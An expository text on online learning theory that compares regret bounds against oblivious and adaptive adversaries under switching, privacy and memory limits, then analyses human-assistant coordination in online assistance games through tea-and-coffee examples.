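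The gap between expected regret and pseudo-regret can grow linearly with the number of rounds. Suppose a user grows attached to whichever drink she gets on the first day and wants only that drink for the next 1,000 days. An assistant that tosses a fair coin every day loses 500 of those rounds on average. Serving tea on all 1,000 days would also lose 500 on average, because half the time she has grown attached to coffee, and the same holds for serving coffee, so the pseudo-regret is zero. But in every run one of the drinks would have lost nothing, so the expected regret is 500.

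Exp3 is a better learner than this coin-tosser, but its pseudo-regret bound doesn't exclude such a gap, because its loss estimates vary widely. An action with probability 0.01 and a loss of 0.5 gets an estimate of 50 in one round out of a hundred and 0 in the rest. In a particular run, Exp3 may avoid the action that turns out best because it has badly overestimated that action's losses.

High-probability variants address this problem. A bound that holds with high probability for all $K$ actions at once also covers whichever action turns out best in that run. Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, explains that such results used to require the learner to pick an action uniformly at random in at least order $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, which is wasteful if most actions are bad. His alternative, implicit exploration, avoids this requirement by adding a small constant $\gamma$ to the probability in the denominator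 of the estimate. With $\gamma=0.01$, the estimate of 50 becomes 25, and no estimate can exceed 100. The learner slightly underestimates losses but avoids enormous swings in its estimates.

### An assistant that must be consistent

A switching budget is a limit $S$ on how many times the learner may change its action over $T$ rounds. A designer might impose one on an assistant that sets a household's menu or arranges a screen layout, since frequent changes annoy people. No learner with such a budget can handle the contrary tea drinker, who is only a mild nuisance without one.

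Altschuler and Talwar's proof uses exactly her behavior, with two actions and no loss in the first round. From then on, the learner loses every round in which it repeats itself. It has $T-1$ chances to switch and can use at most $S$ of them, so it loses at least $T-1-S$ rounds. Meanwhile, each round after the first adds one unit of loss to one of the two actions, so the better action has a total of at most $(T-1)/2$. Subtracting gives

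$$R_T\ge(T-1-S)-\frac{T-1}{2}=\frac{T-1}{2}-S.$$

For $T=1{,}001$ and $S=50$, the learner loses at least 950 rounds and the better action loses at most 500, so the regret is at least 450. This holds in every run, however the learner chooses when to switch. Even with $S=250$, which lets the learner change drinks every fourth day, the regret is at least 250.

Altschuler and Talwar show that if the losses are oblivious, a budget of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ switches is enough for regret of the same order, apart from logarithmic factors. In this example $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ is about 26, so a budget of 50 raises regret little. With a tighter budget $S$, regret rises to about $T\ln K/S$, which is 69 for ten switches. These figures leave out constants. Oblivious losses also allow sublinear regret if each switch adds a penalty to the loss instead of counting toward a cap.

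The shrinking dartboard algorithm of Geulen, Vöcking and Winkler illustrates how a learner can switch so rarely and still do well. After each round, it keeps its current action with probability equal to the action's new weight divided by its old weight. Otherwise it draws a new action from Hedge's current distribution. If it had Hedge's probabilities in round $t$, then the chance of taking action $i$ in the next round is

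$$p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}+\left(1-\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}\right)p_{t+1}(i)=p_{t+1}(i),$$

because the first term equals $p_{t+1}(i)\,W_{t+1}/W_t$. It therefore has Hedge's probabilities in every round, and against an oblivious adversary it has Hedge's expected regret. A hard cap needs a further step, since this algorithm limits the number of switches only on average, and Altschuler and Talwar supply algorithms that control it with high probability.

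The same low switching rate causes high regret against the contrary drinker. With $\eta=0.1$, the algorithm keeps its action with probability at least 0.905, whatever happened the day before. Over 1,001 days it repeats itself on at least 904 days on average, and its expected regret is at least 404. She can cause this just by tiring of whatever she had yesterday, without an elaborate strategy or ill will.

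The loss is smaller if the learner can choose from a continuous range, as with a thermostat, because it can pick a compromise setting instead of choosing randomly between extremes, and so has less randomness to expose. The learner still does worse against an adaptive adversary. For convex losses over $T$ rounds with $S$ switches, *Private Online Prediction from Experts* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) cites optimal rates of $\sqrt{T}+T/S$ against oblivious adversaries and $\sqrt{T}+T/\sqrt{S}$ against adaptive ones. With 1,001 rounds and 50 switches, these are about 52 and 173, before constants.

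### An assistant that must be private

A learner is differentially private if changing the data of any one round multiplies the probability of any set of action sequences by at most $e^\varepsilon$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. This is meant to keep anyone who watches an assistant's offers from telling what a user wanted on a particular day. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, changing one day's wish can multiply a probability by at most about 1.105, before adding $\delta$. The guarantee is called "pure" when $\delta=0$ and "approximate" when $\delta>0$.

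Each fresh draw loses some privacy because it depends on the data. Li and Ye (2026), in *Private Online Prediction from Experts with Small Losses*, use the standard result that a single draw by Hedge is private with parameter $2\eta$. Under pure privacy, the privacy losses add up to $2\eta T$ over $T$ rounds. Keeping this total within $\varepsilon$ requires $\eta\le\varepsilon/(2T)$, so the term $\ln K/\eta$ in Hedge's regret bound is at least $2T\ln K/\varepsilon$, which makes the bound useless. Under approximate privacy, the total privacy loss grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{T}/\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

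Asi, Feldman and colleagues reduce this penalty against oblivious adversaries by drawing less often. They start from the shrinking dartboard algorithm, whose chance of redrawing depends on the latest loss. That chance is zero after a loss of zero, so a redraw would reveal something about the user. They therefore add forced redraws at a fixed rate. In their version for approximate privacy, that rate is about $T^{-1/3}$, or roughly 10,000 forced redraws in a million rounds.

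They also prove that no such saving is possible in general against an adaptive adversary. The table below assumes at least twice as many actions as rounds and, for approximate privacy, $\delta\le 1/T^3$.

| Privacy requirement | Oblivious adversary | Adaptive adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Pure, with $\varepsilon\le 1/10$ | Regret of order $\sqrt{T}\ln K/\varepsilon$ is possible | Regret is linear |
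| Approximate, with $\varepsilon\le 1/(\sqrt{T}\ln T)$ | Sublinear regret is possible unless $\varepsilon$ is much smaller still | Regret is linear |

For 10,000 rounds, the limit in the second row is about 0.0011, which is very strict. (The paper's introduction gives this limit as $1/\sqrt{T}$, without the logarithm.) The result for pure privacy matters more in practice, because its limit of 1/10 doesn't shrink as the number of rounds grows.

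The proof starts from a problem that private algorithms can't solve well. Many people each have a row of plus and minus signs, and the task is to find the sign of each column on which everyone agrees. The adversary creates two actions for each column, one for plus and one for minus, and takes each round's losses from a randomly chosen person's row. The action with the correct sign has no loss. Once the learner plays that action, the adversary raises the loss of both of the column's actions to 1 from then on. The learner can't keep using a good action it has found, so it must find the signs of most columns to keep its regret low. Finding them would reveal more about the rows than the learner's privacy guarantee allows.

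This adversary resembles a viewer who never wants to watch the same film twice. The result applies to a film recommender with 50,000 titles and 1,000 evenings, which has enough actions, but not to an assistant that chooses between tea and coffee. With few actions, an earlier algorithm by Agarwal and Singh achieves sublinear regret against adaptive adversaries even under pure privacy. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}+K\ln K\ln^2T/\varepsilon$.

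Li and Ye extend the separation to weaker privacy requirements. They consider the case where some action never incurs a loss. Against an oblivious adversary, their algorithm's regret then grows only as a power of $\ln K$ and $\ln T$, divided by $\varepsilon$. Against an adaptive adversary, for any $\varepsilon\le 1$ and with the same conditions on $K$ and $\delta$, the regret must be at least of order

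$$\min\left(T,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\varepsilon\ln T}\right).$$

At $\varepsilon=1$ this is sublinear, so adaptivity increases the regret that privacy adds without making learning impossible. The proof hides most rounds from the learner by showing it each round's losses only with probability $q$, and zeros otherwise. This lowers its privacy parameter to order $q\varepsilon$ and increases its regret by a factor of at most $1/q$. When $q$ is of order $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt{T})$, up to a logarithmic factor, the earlier theorem implies that the modified learner has linear regret. The original learner's regret must therefore be at least of order $qT$.

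Asi, Raman and Saha (2025), in *Tracking the Best Expert Privately*, carry the result over to tracking regret. If the benchmark may change its action $k$ times, the adversary divides the rounds into $k+1$ blocks and repeats the earlier construction in each. Under approximate privacy, tracking regret is linear whenever

$$\varepsilon\le\sqrt{\frac{k+1}{T}}\cdot\frac{1}{\ln\frac{T}{k+1}},$$

provided that $K\ge 2T/k$ and $\delta\le((k+1)/T)^3$. (The abstract simplifies the range to $\varepsilon\le\sqrt{k/T}$.) Over 10,000 rounds, nine changes raise the limit on $\varepsilon$ from 0.0011 to 0.0046 and lower the required number of actions from 20,000 to about 2,200. A designer who wants to follow changing tastes therefore meets the problem sooner. Against an oblivious adversary, sublinear tracking regret is still possible in this range if $k$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$, although the algorithm is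 impractical because it keeps track of every possible plan.

The same paper claims a matching positive result: a purely private algorithm whose tracking regret against adaptive adversaries is of order $\sqrt{kT}/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. This can't be right as stated, because it contradicts the linear lower bound for pure privacy when $\varepsilon\le 1/10$ and there are at least $2T$ actions. The algorithm appears to add too little noise. It adds noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$ to each of the $K$ losses, but changing one round's data can change all $K$ of them, so the privacy loss can be as high as $K\varepsilon$. The lower bound for tracking regret doesn't depend on this algorithm.

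### An assistant that must be small

A memory limit caps how much information the learner can carry from one round to the next. Hedge stores a running total for each action, which may be too much for a small device that chooses among a million songs.

*Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* shows how much memory a learner needs against each kind of adversary under full-information feedback. Against an oblivious adversary, a learner with $M$ words of memory can achieve regret of about $\sqrt{KT/M}$, and $M$ can be as small as a power of $\ln(KT)$. Against an adaptive adversary, about $\sqrt{K}$ words (1,000 for a million songs) are necessary and sufficient for sublinear regret, ignoring logarithmic factors.

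These statements describe growth rates, and they exaggerate the practical advantage of facing an oblivious adversary. The published algorithm starts discarding actions only when a pool exceeds roughly the ninth power of $\ln(KT)$. For a million songs and a million rounds, that threshold is about nine trillion, so the algorithm would save no memory.

In this lower bound, the adversary again makes actions worse after the learner uses them. It divides the rounds into blocks, and once the learner plays an action, that action has a loss of 1/2 for the rest of the block. Other good actions remain, but the learner has to keep finding them because a small memory can't hold enough of them. An oblivious adversary can't do this because it doesn't know which actions the learner has remembered.

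The algorithm that succeeds with about $\sqrt{K}$ words of memory avoids revealing its whole list. In a simplified version, it samples a new set of actions for each block and divides them into as many groups as the block has rounds. It runs Hedge separately on each group and follows a different group every round, so the adversary sees only actions from groups that the algorithm won't use again in that block. For a million actions and a target average regret of 0.1, a block has 100 rounds and the algorithm uses 100 groups of 100 actions. The algorithm also tracks other actions without playing them, and keeps those that do clearly better than its current choices.

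### How far one explanation covers all three

These results suggest that in each case the constraint prevents the learner from drawing a new random action each round, so its next move can be predicted from its past. This explanation fits the switching budget exactly. With 50 switches in 1,001 rounds, anyone who predicts that the learner will repeat its last action is right at least 950 times, and the proof relies only on this predictability.

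For privacy, the explanation fits the algorithms better than the lower bounds. The shrinking dartboard algorithm protects privacy by rarely redrawing its action, which also makes it predictable. But the lower bounds apply to every private learner with enough actions, including one that draws its action afresh each round. In those proofs, the adversary makes the actions the learner has already used worthless, without predicting the next one, and privacy prevents the learner from finding enough new ones. Asi, Feldman and colleagues say that their results don't establish a fundamental connection between privacy and limited switching, and they leave the question open.

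A learner with limited memory falls between these two cases. It can draw at random from a short list of actions every round, but if the list rarely changes, the adversary can infer most of what it might do next from its past actions. To prevent this, the learner must keep refreshing its supply of good actions as well as its random draws. The successful algorithm does so by replacing its lists and using a different one each round.

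A designer can test for the problem that a switching budget creates by training a predictor on everything the user can see and comparing its accuracy with the probabilities the assistant claims to use. If the assistant claims to choose tea or coffee with equal probability but the predictor is right 90% of the time, the bound for fresh draws doesn't apply. The same check matters when a human and an assistant coordinate through shared randomness that nature can observe. A private or small assistant could pass this check and still fail, so the designer must also ask whether users tire of what they have already had and whether the assistant can keep finding good alternatives.

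## What a human and an assistant can learn when preferences are fixed in advance

A learner that rarely changes its behavior is easy for an adversary to exploit but also easy for a partner to understand. Being easy to understand matters in an assistance game, where a human and an assistant want the same outcome and have to learn to work together. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this as a game in which a human and a robot share every payoff, and only the human can see the reward parameters, which never change. An early exact method had to search a set of actions that grew exponentially with the number of possible parameters. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the work by an exponential factor.

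In the online version that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the preference can change every round, and the two parties learn by playing.

### One round of the game

The game has $N$ possible preferences, $M_H$ human actions, $M_A$ assistant actions and a reward between 0 and 1. Nature fixes the whole sequence of preferences before play begins. Each round has three steps.

1. The human sees the current preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and takes an action.
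2. The assistant sees that action but not the preference, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward, which may depend on the preference and on both actions.

A human's action can both earn reward and inform the assistant. For example, a user who puts the kettle on gets closer to having tea and also shows the assistant what she wants.

The human gets full-information feedback, because she knows the preference and can work out what any other pair of actions would have earned. The assistant gets bandit feedback. It sees the two actions and the reward, but it doesn't know the preference, so it can't tell what a different response would have earned.

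A human policy $\pi_H$ assigns an action to each preference, and an assistant policy $\pi_A$ assigns a response to each human action. Write $r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta)$ for the reward that a pair of policies earns when the preference is $\theta$. For a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the $\alpha$-approximate assistance regret is

$$R_T^{\alpha}=\alpha\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)})-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)}).$$

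With $\alpha=1$, this is plain assistance regret. If $\alpha$ is smaller, the two parties need to match only that fraction of what the best fixed pair would have earned.

### Three drinks and two buttons

Suppose a user wants tea, coffee or juice each day and has only a red button and a blue button to press. The assistant serves one drink. The reward is 1 if it is the drink she wants and 0 otherwise, and the buttons have no other effect. Over ten days she wants tea five times, coffee three times and juice twice.

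There are $2^3=8$ human policies and $3^2=9$ assistant policies, which makes 72 pairs. The best pair is easy to find by hand, because once the assistant's policy is fixed, the human should press whichever button brings the drink she wants.

| Drinks the two buttons bring | Tea days right | Coffee days right | Juice days right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea and coffee | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Tea and juice | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
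| Coffee and juice | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Tea from both | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Coffee from both | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Juice from both | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The best pair is wrong on the days when the human wants juice and right on the other eight. If the human and the assistant are right on six days, their assistance regret is 2. For any list, the best pair misses only the least common wish, so it is right at least two-thirds of the time.

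Red can mean tea and blue coffee, or the other way round, and both codes are equally good. If the human uses one code and the assistant the other, they are wrong every day, although each is following half of a best pair of policies. So someone has to find a good pair, and the human and the assistant both have to end up using the same one.

### Finding a good pair without trying them all

In general there are $M_H^N\cdot M_A^{M_H}$ pairs, which is $10^{30}$ with 20 preferences, ten human actions and ten responses. If one player controlled both parties and ran Hedge on every pair, the regret bound over 10,000 rounds would be only 588, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of pairs. But Hedge keeps a weight for each pair, and no computer can store $10^{30}$ weights.

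Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first solve the problem for such a central player, which picks both policies before it sees each preference. As in the table, the player needs to choose only the assistant's policy, since that determines the human's best reply. An assistant policy is a set of signal-and-response pairs, such as "red brings tea" and "blue brings coffee", with at most one response per signal. For a given preference, the value of a set is the highest reward among its pairs.

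This value is submodular, which means it has diminishing returns. Adding an item to a set never helps more than adding it to part of that set. For example, "blue brings coffee" adds three days on its own or alongside "red brings tea", but adds nothing alongside "red brings coffee".

Submodularity lets the player replace the search over sets with a smoother problem, using a method by Si Salem, Özcan and colleagues (2023), in *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization*. The player gives each signal-and-response pair a fraction between 0 and 1, with the fractions for each signal adding up to at most 1. In the button game, the relaxed value on a tea day is

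$$\min\{1,\;y_{\text{red, tea}}+y_{\text{blue, tea}}\}.$$

When some actions earn partial rewards, the value is a sum of such terms. For example, if coffee earned 0.4 on a tea day, the value would be 0.6 times the capped total for tea plus 0.4 times the capped total for tea and coffee together. The relaxed value is concave, so standard methods of online convex optimization can improve the fractions a little after each round. These methods work with $M_H M_A$ numbers, which is 6 in the button example and 100 in the larger one.

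The assistant can't serve half a cup of tea and half a cup of coffee, so the player has to turn the fractions back into a policy by drawing one response per signal at random. Suppose both buttons have fractions of 1/2 for tea and 1/2 for coffee. On a tea day, the relaxed value is 1, but after two independent draws, the chance that at least one button brings tea is only $1-(1/2)^2=3/4$. With $k$ signals that each have a fraction of $1/k$ for tea, the chance is

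$$1-\left(1-\frac1k\right)^k,$$

which is 0.704 for three signals and 0.651 for ten, and approaches $1-1/e\approx0.632$ as $k$ grows. This is the worst case, so the draws always keep at least that share of the relaxed value. (The published lemma prints the factor without the leading "1 −", which would make it 1/4 for two signals. Its stated limit of $1-1/e$ shows that this is a misprint.)

The relaxed value equals the true value for every actual policy, so the value of the best fractions is at least that of the best policy. Rounding keeps at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the relaxed value, so the $\alpha$-approximate regret is at most $\alpha$ times the regret of the convex method. For the assistance game with $\alpha=1-1/e$, the central player's expected regret is of order $M_H\sqrt{T\log M_A}$.

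### Why fast algorithms stop at 63 percent

A better method of rounding would not help in general. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that any fast algorithm with a factor above $1-1/e$ could solve the maximum coverage problem, which computer scientists believe has no fast solution. The problem is to choose $k$ sets from a collection so that together they cover as many elements as possible.

This becomes an assistance game if the assistant can bring one of many platters, each of which suits some of the user's moods, and the user has $k$ buttons. The best policy pair assigns the buttons to the $k$ platters that together suit the most moods. Suppose there are six moods and two buttons. Platter A suits moods 1 to 4, B suits 1, 2 and 5, and C suits 3, 4 and 6. If we start with the platter that suits the most moods, we pick A, and adding either B or C covers five moods, whereas B and C together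 cover all six. With 100 platters and 20 buttons, there are about $5\times10^{20}$ ways to choose the platters.

Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some $k$ sets cover everything from collections in which no $k$ sets cover more than a fraction just above $1-1/e$. A fast learner with a factor better than $1-1/e$ could distinguish them. We could draw moods at random, run the learner for long enough, and check the true value of every policy pair it used. If $k$ platters suit every mood, then with reasonable probability one of those pairs has a value clearly above $1-1/e$. In the other case, no such pair exists. This would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP (RP = NP), which complexity theorists think very unlikely.

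The moods in this argument are independent random draws, which are about as harmless as a sequence can be. So the barrier does not come from changing tastes, and more data would not remove it. It does depend on there being many signals. With two buttons and three drinks, the central player can run Hedge on all nine assistant policies and reach a factor of 1.

A guarantee with a factor of 0.632 can also be weak. If the user wants tea on 70% of days, coffee on 20% and juice on 10%, the best pair is right on 90% of days, and 0.632 of that is about 57%. An assistant that ignores the buttons and always serves tea is right on 70% of days, so it meets the guarantee without learning anything from her signals.

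### A steady human and a quick assistant

The central player exists only for the proof, since nobody controls both policies in the real game. But the human sees every preference and knows the reward function, so she can run the central algorithm herself. In each round, the algorithm produces one policy for her and one for the assistant. She follows hers, and the assistant, which never sees either policy, has to work out its own from her signals and the rewards.

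Adding and subtracting the reward that the planned pairs would have earned splits the regret into two parts. The first is the central algorithm's regret against the best fixed pair, and the second is the reward lost because the assistant did not follow the plan. If the best fixed pair would be right on 800 days out of 1,000, the planned pairs on 780, and the actual human and assistant on 700, then the regret of 100 consists of 20 from planning and 80 from coordination.

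While the plan stays the same, the assistant's half of it is a single fixed policy. Over the whole game it is therefore a benchmark that changes only when the plan does, and the coordination loss is at most the assistant's tracking regret against such benchmarks. If the plan has at most $S$ segments with probability at least $1-\delta$, then

$$R_T^{\alpha}\le R_T^{\alpha}(\text{central})+R_T^{\text{track}}(\text{assistant};S)+\delta T.$$

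The human has to keep her code steady and the assistant has to adapt quickly, because each time she changes her code, the assistant must learn a new one. If she changed it every few days, the tracking regret could be linear. It would be hard to have the assistant stay steady while the human adapts, because the assistant sees too little to work out a good plan for both.

The assistant's algorithm keeps a separate copy of a bandit version of Fixed-Share for each human action. When the user presses red, the red copy picks the drink and learns from the reward, and the blue copy does nothing. The assistant needs to know only its own options and the rewards it gets. Its tracking regret over $S$ segments is of order $M_H\sqrt{M_A TS\log(M_A T)}$.

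The theorem requires the assistant to use an algorithm with the best possible tracking regret, although the paper's abstract says the method works with any no-regret algorithm. Plain Hedge, for example, has low ordinary regret but adjusts too slowly to follow a human who changes her code.

Keeping the human steady requires two changes to the central algorithm, the first of which is to how it updates the fractions. *Improved Differentially Private and Lazy Online Convex Optimization* (Agarwal, Kale and colleagues, 2023) adapts the shrinking dartboard algorithm to continuous choices. The adapted algorithm switches at most $S$ times on average and has regret of order $\sqrt{T}+T/S$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the game.

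The second change Ananthakrishnan and colleagues make is to do the random draws for rounding once, before the first round, and reuse them throughout. The policy then changes only when the fractions do. With a fresh draw every day, a red button with fractions of 0.6 for tea and 0.4 for coffee would change its drink on 48% of days even if the fractions stayed the same.

### How fast the two can learn

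In the published analysis, the central algorithm switches about $\sqrt{T}$ times, which keeps its own regret at about $\sqrt{T}$. The assistant's tracking regret is then about $\sqrt{T\cdot\sqrt{T}}=T^{3/4}$, which sets the overall rate. Over a million rounds, ignoring logarithms and the size of the game, the central algorithm adds about 1,000 to the regret and the assistant's tracking adds about 31,600.

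The same bounds allow a better rate than the paper claims. If the human makes only $S=T^{1/3}$ switches, planning adds $T/S$ and coordination adds $\sqrt{TS}$, so the total grows as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, the human switches 100 times and each term is 10,000. The human plans a little worse, but the assistant has far fewer codes to learn.

To reach regret of about $\sqrt{T}$, the human and the assistant have to agree beforehand on a map from sequences of human actions to assistant policies, and on a random string of human actions. When the plan changes, the human plays the random string as an alarm and then uses the map to spell out the new assistant policy. The assistant watches for the string, decodes the actions that follow and adopts the new policy without having to experiment.

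With two buttons and a million rounds, the alarm is 40 presses long, and four more presses are enough to identify one of the nine assistant policies. During those 44 rounds, the presses don't indicate what the user wants that day, so she may get the wrong drink every time. The number of wrong drinks caused by each switch therefore grows only with the logarithm of $T$, and about $\sqrt{T}$ switches cause about $\sqrt{T}$ wrong drinks in total, ignoring logarithmic factors.

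No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{T}$. If the human has only one possible action, she can tell the assistant nothing, so it faces an ordinary online learning problem with the usual lower bound. Whether the two can reach $\sqrt{T}$ without a prior agreement is an open question.

These rates are informative only for very long games, because the full bounds also contain logarithms and powers of $M_H$ and $M_A$. Approximate regret can never exceed 0.632 per round. For two buttons and three drinks, even with the unstated constants set to 1, the bound without prior agreement stays above that maximum until $T$ passes a billion. With the shared map and string, the corresponding figure is nearly four million rounds. At a million rounds, the published settings allow an average of about 34,000 switches, and announcing them all would take 1.5 million rounds. The theorems establish that learning is possible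 in principle and show which properties help, but a designer can't use them to predict how well an assistant will do in its first year.

### Where the proof needs preferences fixed in advance

The reduction to sets works for one preference at a time, and splitting the regret into planning and coordination is simple arithmetic, so neither depends on how nature chooses the preferences. The proof uses the assumption that preferences are fixed in advance when it bounds the two parts. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues state this assumption when they describe the game and use it explicitly for the random string, and they use it implicitly three more times.

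Agarwal and colleagues write that their regret bounds are "strongly reliant" on losses chosen without regard to the learner's moves. The assistance paper's restatement of their theorem omits this condition, but it still applies. If nature can choose losses in response to the learner's moves, it can exploit the human's slow updates, as the contrary tea drinker exploited a switching budget.

**The single draw for rounding.** Si Salem and colleagues make new random draws for the rounding in every round. Drawing only once gives the same expected reward if the preferences are independent of the draws. Preferences fixed in advance are independent of them, because the fractions depend only on past preferences and on other random draws. Suppose every fraction is 1/3. Averaged over the draws, each drink is available from at least one button with probability $1-(2/3)^2=5/9$. But once the draws are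 made, the two buttons bring at most two different drinks. If nature has seen which drinks these are, it can choose one that neither button brings, and the reward is zero until the fractions change enough to alter the policy.

The assistant's tracking bound compares the assistant with the human's plan, and it holds only if that plan doesn't depend on the assistant's random choices. The plan depends on past preferences, so if those preferences depend on the drinks the assistant serves, so does the plan. The Fixed-Share bound, which assumes a benchmark set in advance, then no longer applies. This is the same gap as the one between pseudo-regret and expected regret, except that the benchmark changes over time instead of being a single action.

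The human and the assistant draw the random string after nature has fixed the preferences, so the chance that her ordinary presses happen to match it is at most $1/T$. If nature could react to what they do, it would see the string at the first announcement. Suppose red currently means tea and blue means coffee. Nature could then choose a sequence of tea and coffee days that makes her ordinary presses match the string, and the assistant would read the next few presses as a new policy.

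Fixing these four steps would not make the general result hold, because the paper also proves that in some games every pair of algorithms has linear regret when nature can react.

### What the model leaves out

The guarantee applies to a human who follows her half of the method. She has to know the reward function, run the central algorithm, and change her signals whenever the algorithm changes the plan, and only then. Few people would do this, but a device might do it for them if it had access to their preferences.

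If the human signals in her own way, the assistant can still do nearly as well as the best responses to her actual signals, as long as she changes her habits rarely and not in response to what it does. But the assistant may learn little from those signals about what she wants. If she presses red every day in the ten-day example, no single drink can be right on more than five days.

A person's signals can also react to the assistant when her preferences don't. Someone who gets coffee after pressing red for tea may well try blue the next day. Her preferences are still fixed in advance, but the meaning of each button now depends on what the assistant served, so the assistant faces an adaptive adversary. The prescribed human avoids this by ignoring the assistant's responses, though someone trying to make herself understood would normally react to them. For the earlier game, the method of Malik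 and colleagues relaxes the assumption that the human is fully rational, but it has no regret bound of this kind.

The assistant has no private information either. A real assistant might know that the milk has run out, and a good pair of policies would then have to let the human and the assistant inform each other. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave this case for later work, along with long interactions in which the human's preference never changes.

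Two further assumptions limit where the results apply. The first is that each round starts afresh, so serving coffee today doesn't leave less for tomorrow. The second is that the assistant learns the exact reward after every round, whereas a real user may drink the wrong thing without saying it was wrong.

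## Why the same pair must fail when preferences are chosen in reaction

Fresh random draws are enough to protect a single learner such as Hedge from an adaptive adversary. They protect a human and an assistant less, because the two draw separately and the results have to fit together. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that in some assistance games, a nature that reacts to past play can force linear assistance regret on every pair of learning algorithms, including the pair that does well when preferences are fixed in advance.

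### One preference too many

Their example generalises the game with three drinks and two buttons to $M$ signals and $M+1$ preferences. The assistant sees a signal and names a preference, and the two players earn a reward of 1 only if that preference is the right one.

Nature knows both algorithms and sees the public history, which here consists of all earlier preferences and both players' earlier policies. It can therefore work out how likely each player is to use each policy in the coming round, but it can't see that round's draws. Write $p_\theta(a)$ for the probability that the human sends signal $a$ when her preference is $\theta$, and $q_a(\theta)$ for the probability that the assistant names $\theta$ after signal $a$. Given the public history, the two draws are independent, so the chance of a correct answer when the preference is $\theta$ is

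$$s(\theta)=\sum_a p_\theta(a)\,q_a(\theta).$$

The rest of the proof is mostly counting.

1. The chance $s(\theta)$ is a weighted average of the numbers $q_a(\theta)$. If it is above 1/2, then $q_a(\theta)$ must be above 1/2 for at least one signal $a$.
2. After any given signal, the assistant names only one preference, so it can't name two different ones with probability above 1/2 each. Every preference with a chance above 1/2 therefore needs a signal of its own.
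3. There are $M$ signals and $M+1$ preferences, so at least one preference has a chance of 1/2 or less. Nature picks that preference, and it does so again in every round. The pair's expected total reward is then at most $T/2$.
4. As in the game with three drinks, the best fixed pair misses only the least common preference, which has come up at most $T/(M+1)$ times.

Subtracting the third step from the fourth gives

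$$R_T\ge\left(\frac{M}{M+1}-\frac12\right)T=\frac{M-1}{2M+2}\,T.$$

With two signals this is $T/6$, or about 167 over 1,000 rounds. With four signals it is $3T/10$, and as the number of signals grows it approaches $T/2$.

If the game has more than $M+1$ preferences, nature chooses $M+1$ of them before play and ignores the rest. The bound holds even if the players know which ones nature chose. The theorem requires at least two signals, because a single signal leaves no code to coordinate on. It also requires fewer signals than preferences, because otherwise the players could agree in advance on a code that is right every time, whatever nature does.

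Private random draws from earlier rounds don't help the players. Even if the human tosses a coin on the first day and lets it guide everything she does afterwards, the assistant can learn about that coin only from the history, which nature has also seen. For the same reason, nature needs less information than the proof gives it. The two draws are also independent given only the past preferences, signals and responses, so nature doesn't need to know how the assistant would have responded to signals the human didn't send.

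### Six days of tea, coffee and juice

The table below shows one pair over six days with two buttons. Each day, the players choose a code based on earlier wishes, and nature then picks a drink whose chance is 1/2 or less.

| Day | Code | Chance of being right if she wants tea | If coffee | If juice | Nature picks | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red for tea; blue for coffee or juice, with a coin toss | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | coffee | 0.5 |
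| 2 | Red for coffee; blue for tea or juice, with a coin toss | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | juice | 0.5 |
| 3 | Red for coffee; blue for juice | 0 | 1 | 1 | tea | 0 |
| 4 | Red brings tea 70% of the time, blue brings coffee 70% of the time, and both otherwise bring juice | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | juice | 0.3 |
| 5 | Red for juice; blue for tea or coffee, with a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | coffee | 0.5 |
| 6 | The same as on day 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | tea | 0.5 |

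The pair is right 2.3 times in expectation. Each drink has come up twice, so a fixed code for any two of them would have been right on four days. The expected regret is therefore 4 − 2.3 = 1.7.

The players made mistakes on days 3 and 4, because they left one drink with less than a one-half chance of being served correctly. Their best strategy against this nature is to give one drink its own button and toss a fair coin for the other two. Over six days, this strategy would have brought three right drinks on average, while there is always some fixed code that is right on at least four of the six days. The difference of one day is the theorem's $T/6$.

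### Measuring both results by the same standard

The guarantee for preferences fixed in advance is measured against only about 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned, while this lower bound is on exact regret, which is measured against the full amount. The two results therefore don't yet show that the earlier guarantee fails when preferences are chosen in reaction.

The paper doesn't compare them on the same scale, but the arithmetic is short. With $\alpha=1-1/e$, steps 3 and 4 give

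$$R_T^{\alpha}\ge\left(\alpha\,\frac{M}{M+1}-\frac12\right)T.$$

The bracket is positive only if $M/(M+1)$ exceeds $1/(2\alpha)\approx0.791$, which requires at least four signals. All figures in the table are per round.

| Signals | Best fixed pair earns at least | Exact regret at least | 63.2% of the second column | Approximate regret at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.421 | no positive bound |
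| 3 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.474 | no positive bound |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.506 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.409 | 0.575 | 0.075 |
| Very many | 1 | 0.5 | 0.632 | 0.132 |

With four signals the margin is small, about 57 over 10,000 rounds, but it still grows linearly with the number of rounds. So no pair can keep the earlier guarantee in this game when nature reacts.

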